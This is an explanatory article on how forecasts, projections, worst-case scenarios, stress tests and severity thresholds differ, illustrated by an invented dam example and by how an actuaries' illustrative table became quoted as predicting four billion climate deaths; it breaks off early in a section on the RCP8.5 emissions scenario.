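# Worst-case scenarios, illustrative figures and forecasts: how expert risk numbers come to be quoted as predictions

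## Forecasts, projections, scenarios, stress tests and expert guesses: what each kind of number says

Organisations that study danger publish many of their findings as numbers, such as deaths, degrees of warming, losses in a recession or the percentage chance of a catastrophe. These numbers look alike but are produced in very different ways. Some are what experts think will happen. Others are the result of an assumption, a measure of how bad an event a bank should be able to survive, or the line a committee has drawn between "severe" and "extreme". A figure's *label* is the wording that specifies which kind it is and the conditions under which it holds. People often mistake a figure without its label for a prediction, as they did with "four billion deaths at 3°C", which began as an entry in an actuaries' risk table.

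### An invented example

Suppose engineers study a dam above a city and agree on the chances for the next five years. There is a 90% chance that the dam holds and nobody dies. There is a 9% chance that it fails after a warning, so that most people get out and 1,000 die. There is a 1% chance that it fails at night with no warning, so that nobody leaves and 50,000 die.

A journalist who asks how many people the dam will kill can get several correct answers. The *mode*, the single most likely value, is 0. The *median*, the value with half the probability on each side, is also 0, because zero deaths already takes up 90% of the probability. The *expected number* is the average of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

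0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 50,000 = 590

The figure of 590 deaths is the average toll over a great many dams like this one, and no single outcome in the example kills that number of people. If the dam fails, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 people die and a 10% chance that 50,000 do, so the expected toll given a failure is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 50,000 = 5,900. The worst case is 50,000 deaths.

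It is therefore accurate to write "Experts say 50,000 could die" but not "Experts predict 50,000 deaths", since the same engineers are 99% sure that the toll will be lower.

| Kind of figure | Question | What would show it wrong | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast (prediction) | What will happen, or how probable is it, all things considered? | A run of similar forecasts that come true much more or less often than stated | How strongly to expect the event |
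| Expert guess | What does this expert believe? | The same, if the expert has made enough such judgements to check | An informed person's belief |
| Projection | What does the model give if the assumptions hold? | The assumptions hold and the outcome differs | What follows from the assumptions |
| Scenario | How might events unfold? | A contradiction or an impossible step | That events could go this way |
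| Worst-case scenario | How bad could it get? | Proof that it cannot happen, or a worse outcome that can | Roughly where the bad end lies |
| Reasonable worst case | How bad an event should planners prepare for? | Evidence that it is implausible, or too mild | What the government prepares for |
| No-action scenario | What follows if nobody changes policy or behaviour? | Nobody acts and the outcome differs | How much action could gain |
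| Stress test | Would this institution or plan survive a severe scenario? | A real shock of that size with very different losses | How strong the institution is |
| Reverse stress test | What would it take to break it? | A failure by an easier route that the testers missed | Where the institution is weak |
| Severity threshold | How large must a loss be to count as "extreme"? | No event can; critics can only argue for a different line | What the category's name means |

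### Forecasts and expert guesses

"The dam has a 10% chance of failing within five years" is a forecast. If the dam then fails, the forecast may still have been a good one. Baruch Fischhoff (2012), in *Communicating Uncertainty*, points out that a single event can refute a probability only if the forecaster gave it a 0% chance and it happened, or a 100% chance and it did not. Other probabilities have to be checked against many events. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Fischhoff cites research that found American rain forecasts well calibrated, and Philip Tetlock's long study of foreign-policy experts, which found them generally overconfident.

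A single event does provide a little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one engineer put the chance of a dam failing at 10%, another put it at 70%, and the dam stands. The first engineer gave that outcome a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.3, so it favours the first engineer's forecast by three to one. That is useful evidence, but far too weak to refute the second forecast.

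An expert guess is a probability or quantity that an expert estimates from judgement rather than from a model or a record of past cases. In October 2005, when public health officials feared a pandemic of H5N1 bird flu, Fischhoff and colleagues asked a group of experts for the probability that the virus would spread efficiently between humans within three years. Most of the public health experts answered around 10%, but a minority gave higher figures, as did technology experts invited to the same meeting. Fischhoff suspects that the technology experts had seen how concerned the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. The answers show what informed people believed in 2005. They are not measured frequencies, because there had been no H5N1 pandemics to count.

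### Projections and the word "if"

A projection has the form "if X, then Y", and its publisher doesn't claim that X will happen. Population projections are a common example. In January 2025 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) projected that the UK population would grow from 67.6 million in mid-2022 to 72.5 million in mid-2032. Its main assumption was that net migration would fall to 340,000 a year by mid-2028 and stay there, and it wrote that this "should not be viewed as a forecast". In its next set of projections, in April 2026, the ONS cut the assumed figure to 230,000. Actual net migration in the year to June 2026 was 77,000, according to Xinhua's *Britain's net migration falls to lowest level since 1997, excluding pandemic period* (2026). The low migration makes the 2025 projection much less useful but not false, because the condition it depends on has so far not been met.

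The dam shows how much the small word carries. "If the dam fails at night and nobody leaves, 50,000 people die" may be entirely certain. The chance of 50,000 deaths is still only 1%, because a conditional claim has to be multiplied by the chance of its condition:

P(X and Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X) = 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Leaving out the "if" presents a 1% chance as a certainty. It also distorts less dramatic figures. The expected toll is 5,900 if the dam fails, but 590 once the chance that it holds is included, so a writer who reports "an expected toll of 5,900" overstates it tenfold.

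Some critics suspect that people start calling a forecast a "projection" after it has gone wrong. Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, argues that a bad forecast reveals a flawed model whatever its maker later calls it. The Social Market Foundation, a British think tank, finds the ONS's distinction between projections and forecasts "unreasonable" and notes that the two words have the same etymology. The etymology settles little, but Briggs has a point, because nobody could identify a bad model if modellers could blame every miss on the assumptions.

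A projection can be tested by first checking whether its assumptions held and then, where they roughly did, comparing it with what happened. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) did this for 14 public rounds of projections that pooled the work of several modelling teams. In half of the rounds, a virus variant that the scenarios had not anticipated took over, on average 22 weeks in, and the researchers set aside the weeks after that. They then compared the projections with the record for the weeks and scenarios that had stayed closest to reality. A 95% range should contain the true figure 95% of the time, but the pooled ranges did so only about 79% of the time, and those of a typical single model about 40%. The projections were therefore overconfident even when their assumptions were close to what happened.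 The ONS (2025) has also published a comparison, going back to 1971, of its projections with later population estimates.

A harder complaint to answer is that people need a forecast and will use the main projection as one. The ONS lists fiscal forecasts and pensions among the uses of its figures, and its statisticians choose assumptions that fit past trends and expert advice. IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, has adopted a definition under which a projection becomes a forecast once someone labels it "most likely". Newsrooms also call projections forecasts. Arise News' *UK downgrades population forecast as immigration declines* uses the word in its headline, although the ONS stresses in the article that its projections are not definitive forecasts.

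Specialists don't all use these words the same way either. Demographers at the ONS and the epidemiologists Howerton and colleagues distinguish a projection from a forecast by its "if", the condition it depends on, though Howerton and colleagues see "no bright line" between the two. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, makes the same distinction. Its definition, reproduced in the Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection*, says that a projection depends on assumptions that "may or may not be realized". But in the American Meteorological Society's glossary entry *climate prediction*, "projection" is the common term for longer-range predictions with more uncertainty, so the difference is one of degree. Bray and von Storch (2009), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, surveyed climate scientists and found that about 29% associated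 projections with *probable* developments and about 20% associated predictions with merely *possible* ones, both contrary to the IPCC's guidelines. Checking for a stated condition is therefore more reliable than going by the word used.

### Scenarios and worst cases

A scenario is a description of one course of events, chosen for exploration or planning and usually given no probability. In a scenario for the dam, a week of rain might fill the reservoir, a gate might jam after midnight, and the siren might have no power. Each added detail makes the scenario easier to plan around but less probable than the plain statement "the dam fails". The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* requires a scenario to be plausible and internally consistent, and states that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts".

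A worst-case scenario comes from the bad end of the range, and its writer chooses how far out to go. The engineers could have got a figure above 50,000 by assuming a festival in the valley on the night of the failure. Because planners could keep adding such details indefinitely, the British government works with a *reasonable worst case*, a severe scenario that it still judges plausible enough to prepare for. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes it as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Officials then judge its likelihood separately. In the register's pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and the government puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at between 5% and 25%. A worst case is therefore not necessarily remote, but it is not the central expectation either. UKHSA's *Health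 Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), in which the UK Health Security Agency applies much the same method to health hazards, warns that these scenarios are "not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

The dam's 50,000 deaths are also a no-action figure, because the engineers assumed that nobody would leave. If the siren sounds, residents walk uphill and 1,000 people die, the warning has worked and the engineers' figure was not a mistake. Climate researchers use emissions scenarios with no further climate policy in the same way. The IPCC (2014) describes them as "counterfactual constructions", which analysts compare with scenarios in which governments act. In the 2023 edition of Britain's risk register, the Cabinet Office gave a pandemic toll of up to 840,000 deaths, which was both a reasonable worst case and a no-action figure. It was the toll of an "unmitigated" pandemic, with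 no allowance for people changing their behaviour or for government measures that cut transmission.

### Stress tests and severity thresholds

A stress test uses a severe scenario to learn about the thing being tested. In *Stress testing* (2026), the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank supervision, calls for conditions that are "severe but plausible". Testers estimate what those conditions would do to a bank and may compare its remaining capital with a minimum called the hurdle rate. Suppose an insurer in the valley has enough money to pay 20,000 death claims, and a stress test finds that the night failure would ruin it. This result describes the insurer's reserves, and it would be the same whether the chance of the night failure were 1% or 0.01%.

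A reverse stress test starts from a ruinous outcome and works back to what could cause it. The insurer asks what could produce more than 20,000 claims and finds that it would take a failure with no warning, so the siren's power supply matters to the insurer's survival. New Zealand's central bank ran a reverse stress test in 2024, which, like the usual kind, did not give the odds of a recession. Adams-Kane explains that in the usual test banks all estimate the effects of one prescribed recession, but this time each bank started from a specific capital outcome and worked back to a plausible scenario that would cause it.

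Severity thresholds involve the least prediction of any of these numbers, even though they look the most like predictions. In the scoring table that UKHSA uses, 201 to 1,000 deaths count as "moderate" and 5,001 or more as "catastrophic", but these figures are category boundaries, not predicted death tolls. On this scale, the dam's smaller failure would be moderate and its larger one catastrophic.

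### Why planners study outcomes that they think unlikely

Of the 590 expected deaths in the example, 500 come from the outcome with a 1% chance. A city council that planned for the most likely outcome would expect no deaths and buy nothing. If it instead bought a siren with its own power supply, so that a warning always went out and any failure killed 1,000 people, expected deaths would fall from 590 to 100. That entire reduction comes from the outcome to which the engineers give a 1% chance.

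The IPCC considers what it calls low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes because an outcome with very large consequences can be a material risk even when it is not the most likely one. Fischhoff applies the same reasoning to bird flu. The experts expected about 15% of those infected to die, so a 10% chance of efficient spread is ample cause for concern.

The argument needs at least a rough estimate of probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of 50,000 deaths adds 0.00005 to the expected number of deaths, which would not justify spending much on a siren. This is why the British planners discard the extremes and score likelihood as well as impact. A worst case published without a probability can give a council reason to inspect its dam, but the council cannot work out from it how much to spend.

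### Two opposite errors

Another mistake is to dismiss a worst case as worthless because it did not happen. Suppose the dam is still standing after five years, and a columnist writes that the engineers' 50,000 deaths never came. The engineers had given a 90% chance that nobody would die. Something similar happened after the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which was milder than the scenario in Britain's plans. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2010) had to explain that the mild outbreak did not change the risk of another pandemic, and that the next one might differ in severity. In the bird flu case, Fischhoff observes that officials who seemed to imply a 70% chance of a pandemic would look alarmist when none came, while 10% would have been easy to defend. He found no such probability in the voluminous news coverage, so the public could not tell which the officials had meant.

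People can make the same mistake before anything has happened. A critic might say, "The most likely number of deaths is zero, so talk of 50,000 is scaremongering." Zero is the most likely number, as the engineers would agree, and they never said it was 50,000. To refute their estimate, the critic has to challenge either the 50,000, perhaps by showing that fewer people live below the dam, or the 1%, by showing that the dam could not fail without warning.

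## The actuaries' risk table and "four billion deaths at 3°C"

In January 2025 a group of British actuaries and climate scientists proposed that governments look after the planet much as actuaries look after a pension fund. Actuaries calculate risks for insurers and pension schemes, and they call a scheme solvent if it can keep paying what it owes. *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, Saye and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to the natural world, which is solvent in this sense as long as it keeps supplying the food, water and stable climate that societies need. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), Britain's chartered body for the profession, published the report with the University of Exeter.

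Most of it is about method. Trust and colleagues point out that they did no new scientific research, and their assessments are samples of what an annual risk report to governments might look like. Company risk committees often use a grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The team drew one for the world, so they had to define each level of impact. Their definitions are in a table on page 32, in the first appendix, and "four billion deaths at 3°C" comes from its top row.

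### What is in the table

The table has five levels of severity and five columns, for economic loss, human deaths, climate, nature and society. These are the entries in the first three columns:

| Rating | GDP loss | Deaths | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 50% or more | 50% or more, over 4 billion | 3°C or more by 2050 |
| Catastrophic | 25% or more | 25% or more, over 2 billion | 2°C or more by 2050 |
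| Decimation | 10% or more | 10% or more, over 800 million | Limited to 2°C by 2050 |
| Severe | 5% or more | 5% or more, over 400 million | Limited to 1.5°C by 2050, after an overshoot |
| Limited | 1% or more | 1% or more, over 80 million | Below 1.5°C by 2050, with limited overshoot |

The nature and society columns contain descriptions. "Extreme" includes a high level of extinction among higher life forms and the failure of states, and "catastrophic" includes the involuntary migration of billions of people. A separate scale defines likelihood terms, from "extremely unlikely" (below 1%) through "possible" (40–60%) and "likely" (60–90%) to "highly likely" (90% or more).

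Anyone can calculate these death tolls without a climate model by taking percentages of the world's population of about 8 billion: 1% is 80 million, 5% is 400 million, 10% is 800 million, 25% is 2 billion and 50% is 4 billion. The GDP column has the same percentages at every level. An earlier version of the table appeared in December 2024 in *Planetary Solvency* (Trust, 2024), an article about the project for a magazine read by European actuaries. Its "extreme" cell had 50% of humanity next to "> 2 billion deaths", although 2 billion is only a quarter of humanity. By January the figure was 4 billion. An arithmetic correction would explain the doubling, and Trust and colleagues cite no new evidence on deaths that would explain it.

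In the caption they call the definitions "illustrative". In the copy now on the IFoA's website, they add that a risk matrix is "a methodology for ranking potential impacts, not a prediction or central scenario", and refer readers to two earlier pages for help interpreting it. They plotted four of the table's five columns (climate, nature, society and the economy) on their grid but left out deaths, the column that made the report famous. On page 27, one of those two pages, they explain that "very limited research has been carried out" on how these interacting risks could kill people on a large scale.

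### Reading along the row

The misreading probably starts with a reader who wants to know what 3°C of warming would do. They find 3°C in the top row, see over 4 billion deaths in the same row, and join the two with "at" or "if", which makes the warming the cause of the deaths. But the cells in a row have only their severity rating in common. A company might rate both a £10 million loss and the death of an employee as "severe" without implying that one causes the other.

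Trust and colleagues give a real counter-example on page 27. The world had already warmed by about 1.3°C, which they rated "severe" in the climate column, but they rated economic losses and deaths as only "limited", which is a different row of the table.

Reading across the other rows also gives implausible results. In the bottom row, the table's best outcome, warming stays below 1.5°C and more than 80 million people die. If warming stops at exactly 2°C, the toll is over 800 million, and if it goes slightly higher, the toll rises to over 2 billion.

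Still, the publishers made the mistake easy, because Trust and colleagues use the names of the rows in their forecasts as well as in their definitions. They judge "catastrophic" warming to be highly likely before 2050 and "extreme" warming to be "possible to likely", which on their own scale means between 40% and 90%. These forecasts are bold. In *Could Four Billion People Die at 3°C?*, the climate writer David Spratt (2026) takes the current rate of warming to be 0.3 to 0.35°C per decade and calculates that the world would reach 3°C in about 50 years. A reader who turns to the appendix to learn what "extreme" means finds four billion deaths. Combining that figure with the forecast gives at least a 40% chance that half of humanity dies, which Trust and colleagues never asserted.

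The IFoA's one-page summary for policymakers, *Planetary Solvency* (2025), prints one row of the table as a list, defining "Catastrophic impacts" as a GDP loss of over 25%, over 2 billion deaths, warming of 2°C or more and six further items. On the same page, the IFoA calls catastrophic or extreme impacts "eminently plausible" without immediate action and omits the word "illustrative". At a presentation two weeks after publication, Lenton, Saye and their co-presenters showed slides of the table twice, the second time with only the top two rows. Neither slide included the word "illustrative" or the note that the table was not a prediction.

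Even the caution on page 27 is weaker than it looks. Trust and colleagues write that catastrophic warming does not mean an "immediate" catastrophe in the economy or in mortality, so a reader could suppose that one follows later. They add that worse climate and nature risks make severe effects on society more likely. That claim is reasonable, but it includes no number of deaths for any temperature.

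### From the newspapers to a campaign

The Guardian turned the table row into a sentence on the day of publication. Its article, *Global economy could face 50% loss in GDP*, led with the economic figure, but further down it said that at 3°C or more by 2050 "there could be more than 4 billion deaths", along with failing states and extinctions. David Armstrong McKay, a geographer at the University of Sussex, reproduces that sentence in climatetippingpoints.info's *Fact-Check* (2026). In the article's next sentence, Sandy Trust, the report's lead author, said that there was no realistic plan to avoid "this scenario". The IFoA's press release (2025) contains almost the same remark, but there it follows a passage about the GDP loss and climate tipping points, and the release gives no death toll. The newspaper's placement made it look as if Trust was describing a scenario with four billion deaths.

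The Guardian had kept "could" and "by 2050", but others dropped them within hours. A forum user called hatrack reposted the story that morning under the title *Actuarial Study Projects 4 Billion Deaths At 3C Increase* (2025). In South Korea, Asia Business Daily's *If This Continues, 4 Billion Will Die... 'Earth Bankruptcy' Scenario Emerges* cited the Guardian and used the word "predicted" to describe what the report said.

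Roger Hallam, who co-founded the protest groups Extinction Rebellion and Just Stop Oil, did more than anyone to spread the number. Armstrong McKay quotes him as saying that an analysis by the British insurance sector found that 4 billion people could die at 3°C and 2 billion at 2°C, and that this was "the minimum". The minimum presumably comes from the ">" sign in the table, where "> 4 billion" marks the start of a category. Hallam's wording treats it as a forecast that at least 4 billion people would die. He was also wrong to credit the insurance sector with an analysis, because the IFoA is a professional body and learned society that describes its research as non-commercial.

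In March 2026 Hallam named a campaign, "4 Billion Dead", after the figure. Simmens (2026), in *4BD Launch Event*, told a climate mailing list that the new group claimed 4 billion people were at risk of dying by mid-century, and added, "I'm not a big fan of making claims like that." The campaign's own wording then became stronger. In an invitation connected with a silent procession through London on 18 April, 4 Billion Dead (2026) cited the report for the view that 4 billion deaths were "a distinct possibility this century". By the summer its supporters were reading that the British insurance industry had produced a report "predicting at least 4 billion deaths at 3C of global warming".

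Media Lens, a British group that criticises press coverage, quotes that later appeal in an article published by ZNetwork as *4 billion dead*. Media Lens treats the rows as scenarios and writes that the report "estimated that there would be at least 4 billion deaths" at 3°C. It also noticed that the number appeared only in an appendix, which might suggest that it was not a finding, but was more struck by how few journalists had mentioned it. It found no article on the report in any national newspaper other than the Guardian and its sister paper the Observer, and called the silence "propaganda by omission". The article later calls the figure a "worst-case scenario", so Media Lens was at least partly aware of the label.

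People with relevant expertise repeated the number too. According to Armstrong McKay, Bill McGuire, an emeritus professor of geophysical and climate hazards, called it a prediction by actuaries. The environmentalist Jonathon Porritt concluded from the "catastrophic" row that 2 billion people would be dead in 25 years. Armstrong McKay allows that some of these reactions could be honest misreadings, since the press had reported the numbers as if they were empirical estimates and someone skimming the report could miss the word "illustrative".

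### The "agreed fact" in court

Hallam has also said that a criminal court accepted "4 billion deaths at 3°C" as an agreed fact. This claim has some basis. On 11 September 2025 a jury at Guildford Crown Court acquitted three Just Stop Oil supporters who had climbed gantries over the M25 motorway in 2022. The jury had heard a list of facts agreed between the prosecution and the defence, including several about the climate. In a later press release, Just Stop Oil (2025) summarised one of them as "up to four billion deaths are projected under certain climate scenarios".

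If that summary is accurate, the agreed fact was vaguer than Hallam's version. It gave no temperature, and "up to" made four billion a maximum, whereas Hallam calls it a minimum and the table uses it as the lower boundary of a category. The temperature came from Sam Holland, one of the defendants. Moore (2025), in *Just Stop Oil activists walk free, blast government's 'unimaginable evil'*, reports that Holland told the jury in a closing speech that if warming reached 3°C by 2050 "there could be four billion human deaths", and attributed this to the world's leading scientists. The table's top row also pairs 3°C by 2050 with four billion deaths.

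An agreed fact is a statement that neither side disputes, so nobody at Guildford had to prove the number. The defendants admitted what they had done, and according to Just Stop Oil, the judge let the jury decide whether the defendants had a reasonable excuse. At a later trial over the same protests, at Southwark Crown Court, the prosecution refused to agree any climate facts, and the judge ruled out reasonable excuse as a defence. That jury convicted all six defendants.

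The figures in the top two rows seem to have come up at another trial in February 2026, when six health workers stood trial for breaking windows at the London offices of the bank JP Morgan. *Doctors cleared of criminal damage* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the psychiatrist Juliette Brown told the jury that what people do now would decide "if it's two billion or four billion" climate-related deaths in our lifetime. Brown did not name a source in the quoted passage, but if the numbers come from the table, she was presenting its second-worst category as the best possible outcome.

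### The 50% loss of GDP

The claim that climate change could halve the world economy between 2070 and 2090, by contrast, does come from a calculation. Trust and colleagues took it from an earlier IFoA report, *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023). In a passage about how widely economists disagree, they list estimates of the losses from 3°C of warming by 2100, which range from 2% to 44% of GDP, with other methods giving as much as 63%. They then cite the 2023 report, whose method suggests that we should "expect 50% GDP destruction" at some point between 2070 and 2090.

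That method uses a damage function, which is a formula that turns a temperature into an economic loss. The analyst also has to choose a temperature at which nothing of the economy is left. A simple invented version shows how much depends on this choice. Let *T* be the warming and *R* the temperature of total ruin:

Loss = (T / R)²

The loss at 3°C is (3/4)², or 56%, if ruin comes at 4°C, 36% if it comes at 5°C, and 25% if it comes at 6°C. The IFoA used different curves, but its results were similarly sensitive to the temperature chosen for ruin. Spratt reports that the 50% loss in the 2023 report corresponds to roughly 3°C, and that other choices of the "ruin parameter" would have given 80% or 30%.

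The IFoA placed ruin where it did because of insurance. In Spratt's account, the 2023 report argued that most assets would be uninsurable at 4°C, and that without insurance there would be no investment and eventually no economy. Its only footnote for this led to remarks about basement shops in New York and Mumbai, made by Thomas Buberl, head of the insurer AXA, at a panel in Davos. Spratt also objects that many households and small businesses already carry on without insurance when premiums rise too far.

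Trust and colleagues say the technique is based on reverse stress testing. Such a test starts by assuming failure, so it cannot be evidence that the failure will happen. The word "expect" was already too strong for this kind of result in the 2023 report, which asked when a 50% loss should be *expected* and said the answer depended "on how you parameterise the distribution".

None of this makes the low estimates reliable. Trust and colleagues object that the 2% figure, which some policymakers still use, assumes that climate change barely affects 87% of the economy and omits many of the risks that scientists now expect. They compare such models to studying the Titanic's collision with an iceberg while excluding the possibility that the ship sinks. Spratt, who finds the IFoA's method "far too narrow", nevertheless cites Australian researchers who put the harm from 3°C at 40% of the global economy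 by the end of the century. A loss of about half is therefore near the top of the range of published estimates.

The wording became more certain as the figure was repeated. In the opening line of its press release, the IFoA wrote that the economy "could face" a 50% loss, but further down it quoted Trust as saying that the report's methodology "shows a 50% GDP contraction" unless the world changes course. The report contains no such calculation. Insurance Journal's *Actuary Group Forecasts Climate Change to Have Massive GDP Hit* (2025) used "forecasts" in its headline. The University of Exeter had also used "could face" in its launch announcement, *Current climate policies risk catastrophic societal and economic impacts*. Less than two months later, its press office wrote in *Risk-informed policies needed to avoid climate meltdown* that the team had "predicted a 50% loss in GDP" if governments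 took no immediate action.

Every one of these versions keeps the condition about policy, with an "unless" or a "without" that marks the figure as a no-action scenario, but drops the assumption about ruin. They could have kept it. The Guardian's article called 50% the "plausible worst-case hit", and IEMA's *Climate crisis could wipe 50% off global GDP* mentioned both the reverse stress test and the wide range of other estimates, although it still concluded that we "should expect" the loss. An early version of the Guardian's story, *Economic growth could fall 50% over 20 years from climate shocks*, confused GDP with GDP growth. An economy growing by 3% a year that loses half its growth still grows by 1.5%, whereas one that loses half its GDP shrinks to half its size.

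### Three accounts of the four billion

Public corrections of the death toll came in the summer of 2026, about a year and a half after the report. Armstrong McKay asked one of its authors, who agreed that the numbers were not based on any specific scientific analysis. In the fact-check, Armstrong McKay concludes that they are at most provisional expert "guesstimates" of a possible worst case, which the team used to try out a method and which later studies should replace with better figures. Armstrong McKay also points out that even if the row did describe a worst case, it would be the worst of many possible outcomes at 3°C and the expected toll would be lower, which many people who shared the table had missed.

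Spratt, writing on 10 August, tried to find out where the numbers came from. A colleague who had worked with the report team was told that the source was *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and others on the catastrophic risks of climate change. Kemp denied this and said the paper makes no forecasts of mortality. Spratt thinks the team probably reused the percentages from the GDP column, so that a 50% economic loss became 50% of humanity dead. Even if the deaths were meant to result from the economic loss, that would be no good reason to use the same percentages. American GDP fell by about 30% between 1929 and 1933, and Spratt notes that death rates did not rise.

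The IFoA has since added a clarification to its web page for the report, *Planetary Solvency*. It says the table contains "severity categories designed to help decision-makers compare risks" and should be read down each column, not across rows. It compares the table to a hospital triage scale, on which a very high temperature and a failing organ may both count as "critical" without one having caused the other. It also says it would be inaccurate to call more than 4 billion deaths at 3°C a projection by the report. The clarification is undated, but it was probably posted after 10 August 2026, because Spratt wrote that day that the authors had clarified the matter "privately" and that a public clarification had been suggested. Armstrong McKay, who last updated the fact-check on 28 August, also mentions only a conversation with an author.

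These accounts agree that nobody predicted four billion deaths, but they differ on whether the number is a guess at the worst case or a threshold. Better research could correct a guess by showing that the true worst case is 1 billion or 6 billion. But if the team simply decided to call the death of half of humanity "extreme", new studies could show how likely the world is to reach that threshold without changing the threshold itself.

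The evidence favours the threshold reading. Every entry in the deaths column is a round percentage of 8 billion, a pattern more likely in a constructed scale than in five separate guesses about the effects of warming. The caption calls the entries "definitions". The IFoA's blog post about the report, *Finding our balance with nature*, describes the work as "creating an impact scale". The author who spoke to Armstrong McKay described a hypothetical worst case "to measure risk against", which is close to describing a threshold.

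The *Climate Endgame* story also makes more sense on this reading. Trust and colleagues say they adapted their impact scale from that paper, which defines "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing 10% or more of the world's population. That 10% is the "decimation" threshold in the deaths column. So one of the team's thresholds probably comes from Kemp and colleagues, but they had offered it as a definition, and Kemp could truthfully deny having forecast any deaths. The 10% threshold applied to population before it was applied to GDP, which also suggests that not all the borrowing between columns went in the direction Spratt proposes.

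The clarification does not mention that the IFoA's own one-page summary had put a whole row into one list. It deals only with deaths, and Trust's statement that the methodology "shows" a 50% contraction is still on the same web page. Spratt also explained to people working on the 4 Billion Dead campaign why they needed to be more careful with the number, but found that "the die had been cast".

Billions of deaths cannot be ruled out. Joshua Pearce and Richard Parncutt reviewed the literature and arrived at a rule of thumb that burning about 1,000 tons of fossil carbon causes one premature death. On that rule, a trillion tons would cause a billion deaths. For 2°C of warming, their figures run from 300 million to 3 billion deaths over about a century, and Spratt scales them up by half to get 450 million to 4.5 billion for 3°C. The scaling assumes that deaths rise linearly with emissions, and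 nobody has good grounds for assuming this at temperatures outside human experience. Armstrong McKay cites far lower estimates of roughly 250,000 climate-related deaths a year in the coming decades, but these cover a nearer period with less warming.

The deaths column also lacks the time period that any total needs. Spratt points out that the seas might take a thousand years to rise fully in response to 3°C. "Four billion deaths at 3°C" could mean 80 million deaths a year for fifty years or 4 million a year for a thousand years.

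### Why the authors lead with the worst

Trust and colleagues have a serious argument for putting extreme outcomes in front of politicians. They say that scientists, in trying to be accurate, are reluctant to go beyond the evidence and have therefore underpredicted some features of global warming. A risk manager asks how bad things could get and acts before the evidence is complete, as a captain slows down for a possible iceberg without waiting for confirmation. They also cite *Climate Endgame*, which found that there are very few quantitative estimates of what happens above 3°C. A government can easily take the absence of estimates to mean that there is no danger. Trust had already said in 2024 that "this isn't scaremongering".

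Their best comparison is with insurance. European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, which means a 0.5% chance of failure in any year. The carbon budgets behind many climate targets give a 50% chance or less of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Trust and colleagues ask why society should accept a risk to the planet that it would never accept from an insurance company.

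The gap is smaller than those two numbers suggest. An insurer with a 0.5% chance of failing each year has about a 22% chance of failing within 50 years, if the years are independent. Missing a temperature target is also not the same as ruin. But the comparison still holds, because a failed insurer does far less harm than a destabilised climate.

Trust and colleagues go further, advising governments to start from the highest estimate of economic loss and lower it only when evidence shows it is too high. According to the University of Exeter, co-author Jesse Abrams likewise wants policies to account for the highest expected risks until there is clear evidence that the world has avoided them. This can be a sensible rule for deciding how much protection to buy when underestimating a risk is much worse than overestimating it. But it also lets whoever publishes the highest estimate set the starting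 point, so the resulting figure should never be reported as a prediction.

The once-in-200-years standard cannot yet be applied to deaths, because the necessary probability estimates are missing. The standard is useful to a regulator because it links the size of a loss to its probability, and Trust and colleagues themselves insist that likelihood and impact must be considered together. The IFoA now says that a full assessment would have to estimate how likely each level of mortality is over a stated period, and trace how warming would lead to those deaths through harvests, water supplies, economies and wars.

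## RCP8.5: a high-end emissions scenario called business as usual

Scientists themselves did much to turn RCP8.5 into a prediction, whereas it was mainly journalists and campaigners who turned the actuaries' table into one. RCP8.5 was for years the standard high-end scenario in climate research. Energy modellers designed it as an example of very high emissions and published it in 2011. Climate scientists went on to call it "business as usual" in hundreds of papers, and many readers took it for a forecast.

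### What an emissions scenario is and what "8.5" measures

An emissions scenario describes the greenhouse gases that humanity might release over the coming decades. Researchers create one using an integrated assessment model, which simulates energy, farming and the economy together. They choose assumptions about population, income, technology and climate policy, and the model calculates which fuels people would burn and how much gas that would release. Climate modellers then use these emissions to work out how the planet would warm.

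RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway". The 8.5 is the *radiative forcing* in 2100, which is the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap compared with pre-industrial times, in watts per square metre. That is roughly the power of one household LED bulb for every square metre of the Earth. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Trump's false claims about the IPCC and 'RCP8.5' climate scenario* that some people mistake the number for degrees of warming. The IPCC's best estimate in 2013 was that RCP8.5 would bring 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C. The range reflects uncertainty about how the climate would respond to RCP8.5 emissions, not about whether emissions will follow that path.

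### Why researchers chose such a high scenario

Climate models need so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a handful of scenarios. The designers of the RCPs wanted a small set that covered the range in the published literature, spaced widely enough to produce clearly different climates. They chose four, with forcings of 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that the forcing in RCP8.5 was at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, and at about the 98th percentile of all published scenarios.

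A percentile of this kind is a scenario's rank among published scenarios. It doesn't mean that the world had a 10% chance of exceeding RCP8.5. If one team had published fifty more scenarios with little coal use, RCP8.5 would have ranked higher even though the world's prospects hadn't changed. The designers didn't assign a likelihood to any of the four RCPs.

In *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011), the modellers describe a world of 12 billion people in 2100, with slow growth in income per person and modest technical progress. They assume that energy intensity, the energy needed for each dollar of output, falls by 0.5% a year. Between 1940 and 2000 it fell by about 1% a year. The difference compounds over a century:

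At 0.5% a year: 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

At 1% a year: 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

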